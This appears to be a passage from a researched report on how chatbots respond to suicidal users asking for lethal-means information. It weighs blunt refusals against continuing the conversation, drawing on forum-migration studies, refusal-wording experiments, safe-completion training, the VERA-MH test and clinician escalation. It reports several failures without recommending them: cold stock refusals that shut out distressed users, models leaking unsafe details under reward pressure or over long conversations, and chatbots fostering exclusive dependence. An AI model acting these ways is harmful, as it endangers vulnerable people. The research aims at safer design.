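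Average posts per person rose on both new sites, mainly because the most active users were the most likely to move. Among users the researchers could match by username, Trump supporters typically posted a little over half as much as before, and incels about 70% as much. The least active quarter of matched users at least doubled their posting, while the most active quarter cut theirs to about a fourth. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues find it reassuring that the move did not inflame the most dedicated users. Part of the pattern may be statistical, though, since people selected for being unusually active or quiet over a few months tend to be closer to average over the next few.

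Those who moved sometimes found a harsher community. When the Trump supporters discussed their frequent targets, such as Democrats, the share of posts that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or about 42% of its earlier average, then fell slightly. The incels showed no significant change in toxicity. Far fewer people were exposed to these communities after the bans, but one community was more toxic, so the findings could be used both to defend refusal and to criticise it.

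Displacement is probably less common after a chatbot's refusal than after a ban. Both communities had leaders who planned the move and urged members to follow, while a refused user is alone and nobody sends him a link. But he does not need anyone to build a new site, because pro-suicide forums already exist. Neither community was about suicide, and people in a crisis may be more determined than people looking for a political argument, or too exhausted to look anywhere else.

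Reddit can quarantine a community instead of banning it, which hides it from search results and shows visitors a warning. Earlier research summarised in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) found that quarantines greatly reduced recruitment but changed existing members' behaviour little. Refusals may similarly deter people who have only begun to look for lethal-means information but do little to stop those who already know where to find it. If so, the users most likely to reach a forum after a refusal are also the ones most likely to have gone there anyway.

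Ahmed's own study looked at what happened on Voat, a rival site, after Reddit banned several communities. It is mainly useful as a warning about measurement. In the Voat counterpart of one community, which mocked fat people, posts and comments rose from 180 in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days after. Those that talked about moving between sites rose from roughly 7 to 260, but their share of the total fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, which could be misread as a decline in migration. Ahmed could not match individual users across the two sites, so the increase in activity does not show how many people moved either.

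Searching for keywords was also unreliable. Only about 20% of the messages that Ahmed's software flagged as describing a move actually described one, and the software found only 13% of all the messages that did. Searching pro-suicide forums for complaints about ChatGPT would probably have similar problems. A member might mention a refusal months after joining, or describe it as one annoyance among many. Even someone who writes "I came here because ChatGPT wouldn't talk to me" is making a sincere guess that they wouldn't have come otherwise.

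### How much displacement would make refusing worse

Even if refusals send some people to worse sources, refusing may not do more harm than answering, because other people will give up the search. Whether the harm to the first group outweighs the benefit to the second depends on how many people are in each and how much their risk changes.

Consider people at risk who ask a chatbot for lethal-means information. Let h0 be the rate of serious harm among those who are refused and find nothing, ha the rate among those the chatbot answers, and hw the rate among those who are refused and find a worse source. Assume for now that finding nothing is safest and the worse source is most dangerous, so that h0 < ha < hw. If a share d of the refused users is displaced to the worse source and the rest find nothing, the average rate of harm after a refusal is:

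(1 − d) × h0 + d × hw

Refusing is worse than answering if this average is higher than ha. Rearranging gives the share of users who would have to be displaced:

d > (ha − h0) / (hw − h0)

The numerator of the fraction is the harm a refusal prevents in each person who gives up searching, and the denominator is the extra harm from finding the worse source rather than nothing.

In an invented example, the rate of harm is 1 per 1,000 for refused users who don't turn to a worse source, 3 for users who get an answer, and 5 for refused users who do turn to a worse source. Refusing then does more harm than answering only if more than half of refused users turn to a worse source. If 20% do, the average rate after a refusal is 1.8 per 1,000, and if 60% do, it is 3.4. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions.

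| Assumption | h0 | ha | hw | Refusing is worse if it displaces more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 1 | 3 | 5 | one half |
| A rupture harms people who find nothing | 2 | 3 | 5 | one third |
| The other source is no worse than the answer | 1 | 3 | 3 | everyone, which is impossible |
| The answer adds no harm | 1 | 1 | 5 | nobody |

The second row shows why premises 2 and 3 matter even in an argument about information. If a cold refusal leaves people more ashamed or more alone, it does less good for those who give up looking, so a smaller share of users would have to turn to worse sources to make refusal the worse choice. Broken trust might also harm the people who go elsewhere. If it raised both h0 and hw by 1 per 1,000, the threshold would fall further, to one quarter.

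Some refused users will find the same information elsewhere and be in the same danger as if the chatbot had answered. They don't affect the comparison, so d should exclude them. Of the 100 people in the earlier example, 90 were in this position, eight gave up and two found something worse, so d is two out of ten. That is well below one half, so with the starting rates, refusing does less harm. Users who find only a second refusal at another mainstream chatbot count among those who found nothing, even though the first refusal sent them there.

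The formula also assumes that everyone who asks is equally vulnerable. People who keep searching after a refusal are probably more determined, and they might have been in great danger even if the chatbot had answered. Comparing deaths among forum members with deaths among people who stopped searching would therefore make the forum look more harmful than it is. A fair comparison would be between what happened to the displaced users and what would have happened to them if the chatbot had answered.

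Nobody has measured any of the four quantities. Research on means restriction and news reporting gives indirect reason to think that ha is higher than h0. Evidence about pro-suicide forums makes it plausible that hw is higher than ha, at least for people who are encouraged to end their lives there. The displaced share is the most uncertain. Evidence from banned communities suggests that most members do not move elsewhere even when leaders urge them to, but those bans differ too much from a chatbot's refusal to be used to estimate the share. Any confident claim that refusals cause more deaths than they prevent, or the reverse, relies on a guess about at least one of these quantities.

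Research on means restriction points against the idea that lethal-means information protects suicidal people. Some people would still argue that answering is safer than refusing, even when a refused user finds nothing elsewhere, because someone who gets a straight answer feels respected and less trapped, and may be more willing to go on living. But the benefits that forum members describe come mostly from talking openly and being understood, and a chatbot can at least let people talk openly without giving them lethal-means information. To defend giving it, supporters of answering would need evidence that the information itself protects people.

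The calculation changes for someone who asks for no information, such as the woman who wrote at two in the morning. For her, ha is the rate of harm after a chatbot talks with her properly, and it could easily be lower than the rate after a stock message. Critics would then have a good case against the stock message even if no refused user ever visited a forum.

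## Declining the information while continuing the conversation

A chatbot can withhold information about lethal means, keep talking with the person who asked for it, and help them reach someone who can do more. Ni and Yang want a version of this, and so does Whiteside. Many critics and defenders of refusal could accept it in principle. It is harder in practice because the chatbot has to do all three in the same conversation. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from people who were not suicidal.

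### One message, three replies

Suppose the man who has decided to die tells a chatbot that he lost his job in the spring, cannot see a way out and wants to know how to end his life.

A referral-only reply might read: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. If you are in crisis, please call or text 988." He learns that the chatbot won't give him the information he asked for. He may also conclude that it won't talk about the job, since "that" could refer to everything he wrote.

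A reply that complied in full would answer his question and whatever he asked next. Even if it were kind about the job and ended with the same phone number, it would be the most dangerous of the three replies.

A chatbot that declines the information but continues the conversation might say: "I won't give you information about ways to end your life. You haven't done anything wrong by telling me, and we can keep talking. Are you thinking of doing this today? You can call or text 988 at any time, including while we talk." If he says yes, the chatbot should encourage him to move away from anything he might use and ask who could come and be with him. If he says no, it can ask about the job. If he doesn't want to call, it can ask what puts him off. In the trial on the Koko app, asking this modestly raised the reported use of crisis services.

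The first and third replies set the same limit and give the same phone number. But in the third, the chatbot says exactly what it is declining, so he knows he can still talk about everything else, and it asks a question he can answer. The chatbot then has to keep to that limit for the rest of the conversation, however he rewords the request and however friendly the exchange becomes.

### The Compassionate Completion Standard

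Ni and Yang give the most detailed plan for such a conversation, which they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. It has ten steps:

1. As soon as a user seems to want emotional support, the chatbot explains that it is an AI with safety rules and promises to say so if the conversation runs into one.
2. When a message suggests danger, the system flags it internally but does not cut the conversation off.
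3. The chatbot acknowledges the user's distress and says that it makes sense.
4. It explains in plain language that a safety rule may limit the topic, and asks how the user feels about that.
5. It offers at least two safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the user trusts or a call to a helpline. If the user is unsure about talking to anyone, it asks what would make that easier.
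6. It responds to the strength of the user's feelings in a steady tone and avoids sounding scripted.
7. It takes responsibility for the limit, with a line such as "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."
8. It plans the next step with the user, for example by working out what to say on the phone.
9. It checks that the plan suits the user and changes it if necessary.
10. It sums up what they have done and explains how the user can resume the conversation later.

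Several steps match what people asked for in interviews. Users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation became sensitive, as in the first step. U1 and U6 liked wording that blamed the system rather than the user. The choice of options would have suited Anna, who had already tried a crisis line, and U1, who feared that calling one might bring the police.

Another common request was for chatbots to ask before they assume, and the standard does less to address it. Under the standard, designers should avoid false alarms, but none of its ten steps has the chatbot ask what the user meant. U5 had only remarked that drinking now made him tired, and a single question would have spared him a lecture about seeing a doctor.

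The chatbot also never asks whether the user is thinking of suicide or intends to act soon, which is a more serious omission. The helpline doesn't appear until the fifth step, and the plan for calling it doesn't appear until the eighth, so a chatbot following the steps in order could spend several messages discussing the feelings of someone who needs help within minutes. Whiteside would have the chatbot first find out whether the person plans to act that day.

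Some of the sample wording could also be clearer. "Some of my safety rules might limit this topic" leaves users to guess what they may say. A clearer version would be "I won't tell you how to end your life, but we can talk about the rest." In another line, the chatbot says the rules exist "to keep us safe", which implies that it is in danger too.

The standard is untested. Ni and Yang call it a design hypothesis and warn researchers not to assume that its present form is complete or the best one.

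### Experiments on the wording of refusals

Researchers have tested some parts of this approach separately, though with everyday questions. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read eight questions put to a chatbot, imagined asking each with a harmless or malicious motive, and rated the chatbot's replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

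The researchers compared a full answer with four ways of withholding one. In a direct refusal, the chatbot only declined. In an explained refusal, it also gave a reason, and in a redirection, it declined but offered something related. In what they call partial compliance, it gave general, deliberately vague information without saying that it was holding anything back. The table shows the average ratings implied by their regression, on a scale from 1 to 7.

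| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Hurt or distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 3.46 |

Participants disliked direct refusals most and partial compliance least. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper that classifies refusals, an earlier study by Wester and colleagues (2024) similarly found that people often considered brief denials more frustrating and less appropriate than replies that informed or redirected them.

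The last column comes closest to measuring a rupture, because it shows how far the reply left participants feeling "personally bothered, hurt, or distressed". Even a direct refusal scored below the middle of the scale, and adding an explanation lowered the score by only 0.38 points. But the participants were playing a part, and none of the study's 20 questions was about suicide. They covered topics such as lighting a fire without matches, classic jokes and checking someone's academic record. A person who has just confided a wish to die has much more at stake. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), another experiment with American Prolific workers, also used replies prepared in advance. It calls for research on safety-sensitive topics, where refusing may have different consequences.

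Partial compliance would also be a poor model for replies about lethal means. It closely resembles the "camouflaged" soft refusals that U1 complained about. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, perhaps because many did not notice that information was being withheld. Users can miss this in a single exchange, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every night will probably notice eventually. Even general information about lethal means may also be too much to give.

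User satisfaction ratings can help a company choose between two ways of declining, but they cannot show whether the chatbot should decline. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred a full answer even when playing someone with malicious intentions, which the researchers call concerning. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise such ratings would be training it to give a suicidal user the information he asked for.

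### From hard refusals to safe completions

Companies have traditionally trained models to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. The model has to infer the user's intent, and this training gives it little incentive to add anything to a refusal. Zheng and colleagues found the same bias in six reward models, the programs that score replies during training. These models often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several scored direct refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. Most of the nine chatbot models in the study seldom used partial compliance.

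In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes changing its training to judge what the model writes instead of what the user asked. The model first learns from examples that reason through the company's written policies. It then practises, and loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity. It gains reward for helping the user directly or indirectly, for example by offering a safe alternative. A model trained this way should learn to follow "I won't tell you that" with something useful, because a bare refusal earns less reward.

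This approach suits questions from people whose intentions are unclear. A chatbot trained this way can tell the worried mother how to make her home safer without first deciding whether she is really a mother, because that answer is safe for anyone to read.

OpenAI reports that the new method made models safer on dual-use prompts, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and considerably more helpful. Their failures were also less severe. The company ran controlled experiments and compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model. Both human and automated evaluators favoured the new approach. But the man has said what he wants the information for, so his message is not a dual-use prompt, and gains on ambiguous questions do not show how well the method works for him.

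Proportional penalties are also risky when the subject is suicide, because a model that can make up for a slightly unsafe detail by being very helpful elsewhere in the reply may learn to include the detail. The penalty for giving lethal-means information would have to be heavy enough that no amount of helpfulness could offset it.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a different way to improve refusals, by steering the model to explain itself and suggest constructive alternatives while still refusing. That is closer to what the man needs, because he should be able to tell that the chatbot has declined something. If a vague reply makes him think it didn't understand him, he has good reason to ask again.

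### What the companies' rules say about ending a conversation

Ni and Yang, citing other researchers' papers, write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit replies that may encourage self-harm and use protocols that end the dialogue and send the user to crisis resources. The claim about ending the dialogue does not fit what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, since on paper both companies already favour declining the information and continuing the conversation. In its May 2024 rules, OpenAI told its models not to quit the conversation, and in its February 2025 rules it asked them to try to prevent imminent harm. In its protocol, Anthropic instructs Claude to remain supportive and to refer the user to trained people.

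A rule against ending the conversation does not guarantee much, however. In the September audit by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash replied every time but almost never offered to keep talking.

Developers of mental health apps sometimes build in the abrupt switch that Ni and Yang object to. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of such apps. One app bypassed ChatGPT and sent scripted messages about crisis lines when it detected talk of suicide or self-harm. The review found that most apps had underdeveloped procedures for crisis referral and little human oversight.

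### Whether a safety test would notice a rupture

Companies are more likely to change how their chatbots refuse if tests penalise bad refusals. The mental health company Spring Health led development of one such test, VERA-MH, which scores chatbots on conversations about suicide. One language model plays 100 fictional users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide, and talks to the chatbot twice as each user (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). The researchers recommend up to 30 turns per conversation. A second model then reads each transcript and answers up to 35 questions about it, most of them yes or no.

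The questions cover five areas: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the proper limits of an AI. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious failure first, and the first failure it finds sets the score. The worst score is "high potential for harm" and the next is "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no failure.

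The referral-only reply to the man would probably get the worst score in one area because it includes no questions about his suicidal thoughts. It would also lose marks for sounding robotic, but that counts only as suboptimal in the scoring guide. The company could remove the serious failure by adding "Are you thinking of ending your life?" to the same stock message, but the man might feel just as rejected.

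The test therefore penalises some causes of a rupture without measuring the rupture. It counts shaming or blaming the user as potentially very harmful, but a user can feel ashamed after a polite message. The test's developers told the simulated users to leave if they felt they would get nothing more of value from the chatbot, and many left in apparent frustration. None of the five areas scores these departures. Counting them would be a simple way to start looking for ruptures, although a language model playing a suicidal person may not give up when a real person would.

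The scoring guide would in some ways favour clearer replies than those Ni and Yang suggest. A chatbot that followed their ten steps exactly would get the worst score for never asking about suicidal thoughts. It might also lose marks for saying that rules "might limit this topic", because the guide counts mixed messages about what the chatbot can discuss as a minor fault.

The scores are fairly consistent. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians use an earlier version of the test to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and a language model scored 0.81 against their consensus. The clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of the simulated users. All six worked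 for Spring Health, and their agreement shows that people can apply the guide reliably, but not whether highly rated replies help anyone.

Spring Health also says that its own AI system's VERA-MH score rose from 76 to 82 after the company gave users more support between the system detecting a risk and a human clinician taking over. Spring Health built the test and reported its own results, but they suggest that a company trying to do well on VERA-MH has a reason to make its chatbot keep supporting the person after it detects a risk.

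### Staying may deepen dependence

A chatbot that keeps talking may become the only one the person talks to. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots that stopped referring sooner presented themselves more often as the user's support (ρ = −0.80). The correlation was almost as strong in replies to the first declined referral alone (ρ = −0.74), so it did not arise simply because some conversations went on longer. The researchers checked their coding against only one human rater, on 100 replies, but Sophie Rottenberg's case raises the same concern. She talked to an attentive chatbot for months, and nobody close to her knew how much danger she was in.

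Companies could build chatbots that offer to talk and still refer users to outside help. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending outside help through an average of 8.17 declined referrals, and it asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. But in the researchers' exploratory coding, none of the 17 chatbots combined persistent referrals, attention to safety, clarity about its own limits and questions about what kept the user from seeking help. In four of the five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one acknowledged its limits less often.

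A company could also design the chatbot to direct users to other people. Ni and Yang's last step invites the user back to the chatbot, with the sample line "When you come back, we can keep building on what's working for you." The chatbot could instead ask the man to call his brother first, and to come back if the call goes badly. It would be harder to know whether this worked, because a company can easily count how often users return but would have to ask them whether they told anyone else.

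The risk of dependence is a weaker objection to continuing the conversation when the person is in immediate danger. A friend who stays on the phone all night may encourage some reliance, but few people would think that a reason to hang up. The objection applies more when someone has relied on the chatbot for many evenings than when they first turn to it.

### Long conversations may wear down the limit

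Every further request gives a model another chance to make a mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model wrongly gives lethal-means information in response to one request in 100, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that someone who asks n times gets at least one answer is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A model that fails once in 100 requests has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50 requests. If it fails once in 1,000, the chance is about 5%. The risk in this example depends on the number of requests, so an hour's conversation about the man's job would add little. In practice, the conversation's length may matter too, since GPT-4o did much worse in OpenAI's longer tests than in its single-message ones.

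Ending the conversation removes the risk only if the man doesn't open a new one. A company could instead have a separate program, like OpenAI's existing classifiers, check every reply for lethal-means information, uninfluenced by how friendly the conversation has become. When the program blocks a reply, the model could write a new one instead of showing a stock message, to avoid the sudden change of tone that users dislike. That would be slower and more expensive, but conversations about suicide are a tiny share of the total.

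The trials that Ni and Yang want should record whether the chatbot ever gave lethal-means information, as well as how users felt.

### A gentle refusal is still a refusal

The man may want only the information, in which case no wording will satisfy him. Zheng and colleagues found that even partial compliance scored 1.41 points lower on satisfaction than a full answer. The gap was 0.76 points when participants imagined a harmless motive and about 2 points when they played someone malicious. A man who wants to die is not malicious, but he too is asking for exactly what the chatbot is withholding. Warmth may even annoy him if it seems like a way of avoiding the question. The chatbot should therefore state the limit plainly, and repeat it briefly if he asks again.

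A chatbot that withholds information about lethal means but keeps talking cannot stop people who are determined to get an answer from looking elsewhere. It can help people who ask how to die but also hope to be asked why. Suicidal people are often ambivalent, so this may be a large group, but nobody has counted how many of those who ask chatbots about lethal means would stay to talk. Even if hardly any would, the gentler reply has little downside, because it withholds the same information as the stock message.

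### Bringing in a human

A chatbot's owner can also have a person contact the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested this with Sona, a mental health chatbot whose clinical team telephones users who may be suicidal. In April 2026, 624 adults recruited through online research platforms answered a standard depression questionnaire in the app, and 81 (13%) reported some thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The system alerted the clinicians to all 81. The clinicians began trying to reach them after an average of 11 minutes, and spoke to 25 (31%).

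In July the researchers repeated the study with 650 people who had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. This time a language model also read each conversation with Sona after it ended and raised an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. Clinicians could now text as well as call. Over 30 days the system raised 284 alerts about 172 people, and clinicians reached 73 of them (42%). Fifteen people completed a safety plan.

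Only one person in the two studies told a clinician they were currently having suicidal thoughts. Repeated calls, emails and texts after this person's first alert had gone unanswered. A month later they answered a text and described concrete suicide plans, but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, and the police visited. The person denied any intention to die, received information about local services and did not go to hospital.

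This outcome can support either side of the argument about escalation. A human learned of a plan that might otherwise have been shared only with an app, and someone went to check. But the police also came to the door, which is what U1 feared. Glasner and colleagues had told participants that certain answers might lead to a call from a clinician, and they suspect that this led some people to hide suicidal thoughts or ignore the calls.

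Those who did speak to a clinician seem to have appreciated it. The researchers interviewed seven, some of whom said the call made them trust the app more. One said it felt good to know "people were concerned about me". Another had expected only to be told to call a number. But several were surprised to hear from a person, including some who remembered the warning in the app, and one wanted a separate page at sign-up saying "we might call you if we think it's necessary". People had similar wishes about refusals, and both findings suggest a notice buried in an app is not enough.

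The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the calls prevented any harm. Most of the people the clinicians reached in each study were already receiving mental health care, and participants were generally employed or insured. They may therefore be easier to help than people who have only a chatbot.

Even when a disclosure is escalated, the chatbot still needs to reply well. Sona's developers instructed it to respond to disclosures itself, because alerts come only after a conversation has ended. In the second study, clinicians never reached 99 of the people who triggered alerts, and 55 of those 99 talked to Sona again after the day of their first alert.

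Few companies could do this for a general-purpose chatbot without raising huge numbers of false alarms. In a separate test, Sona's detection model flagged all 58 conversations that experts had judged to show active suicidal thoughts, and wrongly flagged only two of 309 without warning signs. If ChatGPT's owners ran an equally accurate model on one conversation a week from each of 900 million users, and 0.15% of those users were suicidal, it would flag nearly all of the 1.35 million suicidal users and about 5.8 million others. Clinicians would have more than seven million people to contact every week, and about four in five would be false alarms. Because the test included only 309 conversations without warning signs, the true number of false alarms could be several times lower or higher.

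Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving direct contact for more serious disclosures, which would mean fewer calls and might make fewer people afraid to disclose. Everyone below that threshold would still depend on the chatbot's response.
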